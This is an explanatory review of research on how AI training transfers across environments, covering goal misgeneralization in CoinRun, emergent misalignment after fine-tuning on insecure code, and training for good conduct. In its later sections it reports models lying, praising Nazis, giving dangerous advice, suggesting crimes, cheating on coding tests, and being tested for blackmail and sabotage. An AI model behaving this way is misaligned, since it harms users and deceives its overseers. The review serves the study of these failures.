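In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual environments, including puzzles, board games and mazes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on one category of puzzles at a time, then tested it on held-out environments from six categories. Training on algorithmic puzzles, such as tracing a search through a grid, raised the cognition score from 31.6 to 47.1 and the logic score from 36.7 to 45.8. Training on geometry raised the geometry score from 5.3 to 11.9 but lowered the algorithmic score from 3.6 to 2.5 and the puzzle score from 7.5 to 4.1.

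Meng and colleagues attribute this to breadth. Their cognition category includes rotating objects and completing patterns, whereas the answer to many geometry tasks is a single quantity, such as the area of a shape. They argue that a model can learn to get such answers directly from the picture, an approach that fails on tasks that need several steps.

The paper ranks categories by their total gains across all six tests, which puts cognition first with 33.1 points. However, 16.7 of those points were gains on other cognition tasks. When each category's gain on its own test is excluded, algorithmic puzzles come first with 27.8 points, while cognition drops to fifth with 16.4 and geometry is last with 10.5. The evidence that geometry transfers poorly is stronger, since it was the worst training source for four of the other five categories. But geometry had the fewest environments, and several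 scores were so close to zero that a one-point change could be chance.

Transfer was more uneven between games that take many turns. Training on any of three other games raised the score on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice, from 0.3 to between 26 and 46. Training on FrozenLake lowered the score on the number game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. The researchers suggest that agents learn cautious local moves in FrozenLake, which are poorly suited to 2048 because each move there rearranges the whole board.

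### From office work to software

Mehta and colleagues tested transfer between kinds of work that people are paid to do. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, which involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web research, but no software engineering. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised the same tasks by RL. The percentages of tasks solved were:

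| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back office tasks | The same kind of work | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calls to software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in real software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work at the command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

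The held-back tasks can't establish transfer, so the other five tests matter more. Toolathlon is the closest of these to the training tasks and shares some of their tools. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is more surprising, because the model could not have learned about those software projects from the office tasks.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined how the same model's behaviour had changed on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It also reread the same information less often and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Shorter changes are not always better, but the trained model also edited more of the files that the projects' developers had changed in their own solutions.

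The researchers argue that long tasks of any kind require the same habits. An agent has to choose the right next goal, keep track of what it has found, remember the original requirements while it deals with details, and check its result. The untrained model made two mistakes that the trained model did not. In an office task, it had to choose second-year university courses. It noted that a first-year course was not allowed, then added that course while repairing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it wrote a correct program and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test.

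These examples come from the 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that only the trained model solved. The overall scores suggest that it failed about 35 tasks that the untrained model solved. Such an uneven split is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Ritchie and colleagues did not examine those failures, which could show whether the trained model still makes the old mistakes or whether its new habits sometimes cause harm.

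### What could explain the office result

Mehta and colleagues did not test SFT and RL separately, so it is unclear which was responsible for the new habits. The habits could come from Kimi's attempts rather than from anything special about office work. Yang and colleagues' terminal agents similarly learned to inspect files before acting by imitating DeepSeek-V3.2.

The scoring may also have contributed. During RL, an attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. Some of the improvement elsewhere might therefore come from a greater tendency to attempt and finish tasks. This tendency explains less of the increase in testing, which the scoring did not reward directly.

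The researchers trained the model only once. They also did not train another copy on the same amount of software work for comparison, so it is unclear whether training on office tasks is an efficient way to improve at software. All of them work at Surge AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in the result, so a replication by another group would be particularly valuable.

Performance got worse when the team continued RL for a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks. They suggest that new tasks would have been more useful than more practice on the old ones, but they did not test this.

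### Customer support and coding

Mehta (2026) reports a similar result from training in a single environment, *Corecraft*, which simulates customer support at a company. One pass of RL raised GLM 4.6's score on held-out support tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also added 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench and 4.5 on a test of making several function calls at once. The retail tasks are also customer service, so they are closer to the training tasks than software is to spreadsheets.

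Mehta credits the transfer partly to the realism of the simulated work, but Liu and colleagues found that realism explained little. The studies don't really contradict each other, because neither varied realism while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could test the effect of realism by replacing Corecraft's products and departments with invented words, leaving the tools and rules unchanged, and checking whether the gains on other tests shrink.

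Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), also of Surge AI, trained a much stronger model in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They gave Kimi K2.7 Code 1,700 coding tasks and used RL alone. An attempt earned the fraction of the requested checks that it passed, but earned nothing if it broke a feature that had worked before. The model improved on all six outside tests, including these:

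| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE, adding features to existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Marathon, building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Both the training and the tests consist of coding, so the experiment shows transfer to new sources of tasks and longer projects, but not to a new kind of work. Two of the tests, SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 2.1, also used an unfamiliar harness, the software through which an agent receives observations and issues commands. The gains on these two are weaker evidence than they appear. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the model solved one before training and five after. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score before training comes from another organization's runs, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gain.

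The study does help explain where good habits come from, because the model had no teacher's attempts to imitate. On one task, the trained model had to write a program that unpacks compressed files, with no working version to compare it with. It first wrote a compressor to make its own test cases. RL can therefore encourage careful checking without a teacher, at least in a model that already codes well.

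In its failed attempts on DeepSWE, the untrained model typically passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. Slightly more careful work was enough to turn some of these failures into successes, which may be why 1,700 tasks made such a difference.

On SWE-Bench Pro, office training added 5.8 points and coding training added 4.7. The coding model started at 60.1%, so it had fewer failures left to fix. Coding training reduced failures by about 12%, compared with about 7% for office training, so the larger point gain does not make office work the better preparation.

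### Four kinds of problem instead of one

Most of these studies compare different environments, or increase the number of environments and the amount of data at the same time. In one experiment in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of data fixed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 problems that ask for a program to match given inputs and outputs. They trained another copy on 5,000 of those problems, plus 5,000 of each of three other kinds: finding an input that gives a stated output, working out a program's output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

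The copy trained on four kinds did clearly better on mathematics, which neither copy had been trained on. In coding, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but solved more problems within ten attempts. Unlike the other copy, it did not get worse at medium coding problems while improving on easy ones. In an earlier experiment, raising the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 had brought no proportional gain.

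This is good evidence that variety can matter more than volume, but one of the added kinds may account for most of the improvement. Working out a program's output, for example, takes careful calculation and could be good practice for mathematics by itself. To rule this out, Sancaktar and colleagues would have to train a separate copy on 20,000 problems of each added kind. Their environments are also single puzzles, so the result may not hold for agents that take many steps.

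### One after another or all together

A developer with several environments can train an agent in all of them at once or one after another. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in five environments in turn performed about as well as an agent trained on a mixture. In a shorter sequence, an agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 it reached with TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3.

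Xi and colleagues' agent forgot little, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents got worse in every other environment. The two results are consistent if practice in an environment protects an agent's skill there, since Xi and colleagues' agent had already practiced thoroughly in WebShop. Liu and colleagues' warm-up also suggests that practice has this effect.

The order of training mattered more in environments the agent had not practised in. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft, and 10 points higher in ALFWorld, than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues think it helps to move from an environment with plenty of feedback to a stricter one. They did not test the agents trained in all five environments on a sixth, so their results don't show whether training in five prepares an agent for a new environment better than training in two.

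### From 20 environments to 191

Building environments by hand is slow, so some researchers have language models write them. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 environments as working programs for about a dollar each. Each environment has its own database and rules, and the average number of tools is about 19. A program checks the database at the end of an attempt, so the agent can use any method that reaches the right result.

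Qwen3 models learned first by imitating a stronger model in 140 of the environments, then by RL in the other 51. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 28.9 to 41.9 on a test of function calls over several turns, and from 38.2 to 44.8 on Tau-Bench, a customer-service test with detailed rules.

When Qwen3-4B was trained by imitation on different numbers of environments, its scores rose fastest between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that. Larger subsets probably also contained more attempts, so the results don't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more data. The collection is large enough for an experiment that holds the number of tasks constant. A team could train one model on 35 tasks from each of 30 environments and another on 7 tasks from each of 150, for a total of 1,050 tasks per model.

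In another experiment, Song and colleagues ranked the environments by how closely their descriptions and tools resembled those in the function-call test. Training on the most similar half worked about as well as training on the least similar half. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general than how to use particular tools.

But training on many environments can still leave gaps in coverage. Part of the test removes a tool that the agent needs, so it has to ask the user for help. Qwen3-8B scored 33.5 on this part before imitation training and 33.0 after it. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which had no examples of a missing tool.

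### New tasks or new rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish adding tasks from adding environments, and argue that new rules matter more than new tasks. An agent can do well with one fixed strategy, however many tasks it practises, as long as the rules stay the same. If the commands, their effects or the feedback keep changing, no fixed strategy works everywhere, so the agent has to learn to discover the rules by acting.

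The WebShop results support part of this argument. Practice on easy tasks raised the score on harder tasks in the same shop by 60 points, whereas practice in the shop raised scores in the other four environments by an average of less than 5 points. This shows that new rules are a bigger obstacle than harder tasks, but not that training under many sets of rules removes that obstacle. The experiment with four kinds of coding problem comes closest to testing that claim directly, and its results favoured more varied training.

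The office tasks are a partial counterexample, because they all came from one collection and training on them still helped with software. But each task combined several services, such as a browser, a calendar and a file system, so the agent had to deal with many interfaces, and the collection could count as one environment or as dozens.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to decide such cases. Let a policy act for a fixed number of steps in two environments, E and E′, and record its observations, its actions and the feedback. Then:

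difference between E and E′ = the largest gap between the two sets of records that any policy under consideration can produce

If the difference is zero, the two count as one environment for the agent, even if their programs have nothing in common. For example, two shops that respond identically to every command would be one environment. They would be two if one shop refused returns after 14 days and the other after 30, provided that some agent policy tries a return between those deadlines.

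Under this definition, any detectable difference makes a new environment, however little an agent can learn from it. A library and a warehouse may look different to an agent but work in almost the same way, with tools to list, look up and update items. If many of the 191 generated environments share this pattern, the first 20 may already include most of the useful variety, which could be why the gains slowed after that.

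## Shortcuts and wrong goals that carry over to new situations

When records fit two rules equally well, as with the shop whose 30-day limit on returns never changed, only a new situation shows which rule a system has learned. Software agents often lost skill when researchers moved them to new environments. A system that has learned the wrong rule may instead keep its skill but use it for the wrong purpose.

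### Running past the coin

CoinRun rewards an agent only for reaching the coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles to get to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralization.

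Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident, because they lie in its path. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The researchers think this small advantage may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A hundred thousand levels is more than enough for an agent to learn to play new ones well, but the agent could not learn from their variety which goal was right. That variety may even have been necessary for the agent to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorize sequences of moves, so it would fail on new levels before it could pursue any goal.

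Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. A tiny difference in reward produced this improvement. If an agent that simply runs right picks up 55% of displaced coins, it collects about 99.1 coins on average in 100 levels where two coins are displaced, while an agent that seeks the coin can collect 100.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk in terms of "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and the shortcut call for different behavior. It focuses mainly on cases where such levels are very rare in training but very common once the system is in use.

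How much training variation an agent needs depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that more variation was needed in a maze game, where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

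### Which rule the system learns

Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent signs of progress. In one of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest took one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so the agent could use every key it collected. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless.

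Sometimes two rules fit the training data and neither is clearly the shortcut. An agent trained to reach a yellow line, when later offered a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data made colour a worse choice than shape, so a developer who cares about shape has to supply examples in which colour and shape point to different objects.

Two parts of the same agent can even learn different rules. Besides its policy, each CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it got that far, so its policy had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

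### Dishes in the trash

A robot whose training data always shows the same behaviour in a given scene may learn to ignore its instructions, as the Sokoban models did. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on two tasks that reverse its training data. In the data, robots cleared tables by putting trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. The first task was to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the dish bin. The data also showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. The second task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, for which the team had collected no data.

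The company's earlier models struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did much better. Ai and colleagues attribute the improvement to its better ability to follow instructions. Its training data pair many different tasks with detailed written steps, so a model that ignored the text would make errors on many of them. These examples probably serve the same purpose as the displaced coins, even though they come from other tasks. The researchers did not test this by retraining the model without these examples.

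The generated subgoal images were critical for moving food back to the fridge. The image generator had learned from a large collection of web images, so it could turn the written instruction into a picture of the result. π0.7 then only had to produce the movements that would lead from the current view to the one in the picture.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Narrow training data can also change a system's behaviour far outside the data's subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

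*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a broader test of alignment.

Control experiments show that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on secure code, insecure code, and good and bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Only the insecure code and the bad advice caused misalignment. After training on bad car advice, one copy suggested bank robbery and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment in another control, where the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

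The educational control suggests that the original records are ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun's training data, since they fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". In the control, the user asks for the flaws, so an honest assistant would write the same code and the records are no longer evidence of malice.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, and both were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found misalignment in all four models tested, but these were also large. Size does not fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The type of training data also seems to matter.

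### Characters or distance

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice, along with that persona's other habits. To test this, they used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

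In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken during the harmful training, and that restoring them can realign the model.

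Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question lay from the average of the training questions. After training, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code and code as advice, without changing the content, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. That could help explain why insecure code misaligns fewer models than bad advice does.

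The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single question, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported results from the best-performing layer of each model. The two explanations are also compatible, because a malicious persona could become active mainly when a question resembles the data that strengthened it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause as contested.

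### Mixing in harmless data

Adding good examples limits the spread of misalignment, but how much depends on what the examples cover. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers within one subject, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Their models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The conversations may have protected the models better because they resembled the test questions, though the two groups also used different tests.

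However, the protection largely disappeared when Dubiński and colleagues told the models to format each answer as a Python string. The questions themselves still had nothing to do with code. The shares of misaligned answers were:

| Model | Standard format, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
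| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The same pattern appeared when GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

Training examples of good behavior exclude only the rules they contradict. Harmless responses in ordinary conversations, for instance, contradict "be harmful everywhere" but not "be harmful when the request looks like code".

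Training a misaligned model on good data afterwards can also leave some misalignment in place. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with correct health advice. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could still give misaligned answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 ordinary conversations. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss the problem.

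### Training in good conduct

Good conduct can also spread from narrow data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for conduct such as honesty and caution. It did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health than a model that received the same amount of ordinary training. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

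A model trained on conversations from twelve domains improved on 44 of 53 tests. The one-domain model was given a different set of tests, so these figures do not show whether twelve domains worked better than one. A control run used the same twelve-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and it brought no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the gains depended on the rewards and not only on the wider range of conversations. The model that improved also refused more requests, but it still did better on the questions that both models answered.

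*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) likewise found that supervised training on examples of good conduct made a model safer in categories left out of the training data.

Anthropic's experiments give some direct evidence that variety helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

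It worked equally well to train on just 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. But the quality of the answers was crucial, since misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles.

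In another RL experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests fixed but varied the background instructions and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model's conduct in the dilemmas improved slightly faster. This experiment isolates the effect of variety better than the advice experiment does, and the effect was much smaller.

### Why conduct can spread further than skill

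Training agents in one software environment raised their scores in others by only a few points, while training a language model on 6,000 coding examples could change its answers about money and medicine. This may be because an agent in a new environment needs information that its training data may not contain, such as which commands work there, whereas a language model can already give both good and bad advice, so training only has to make one more likely.

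A reinforcement learning experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers in one subject, and it became misaligned more broadly. The rewards were only scores, so they could not have supplied the content of its harmful answers on other subjects.

Conduct and skill are not completely separate, however. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on good conduct in twelve domains also solved 30.5% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 23.4% for the model with ordinary training. It may have become more careful, which would help with both honesty and programming. Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated (0.107 on average), so good conduct does not seem to be a single trait that training raises or lowers.
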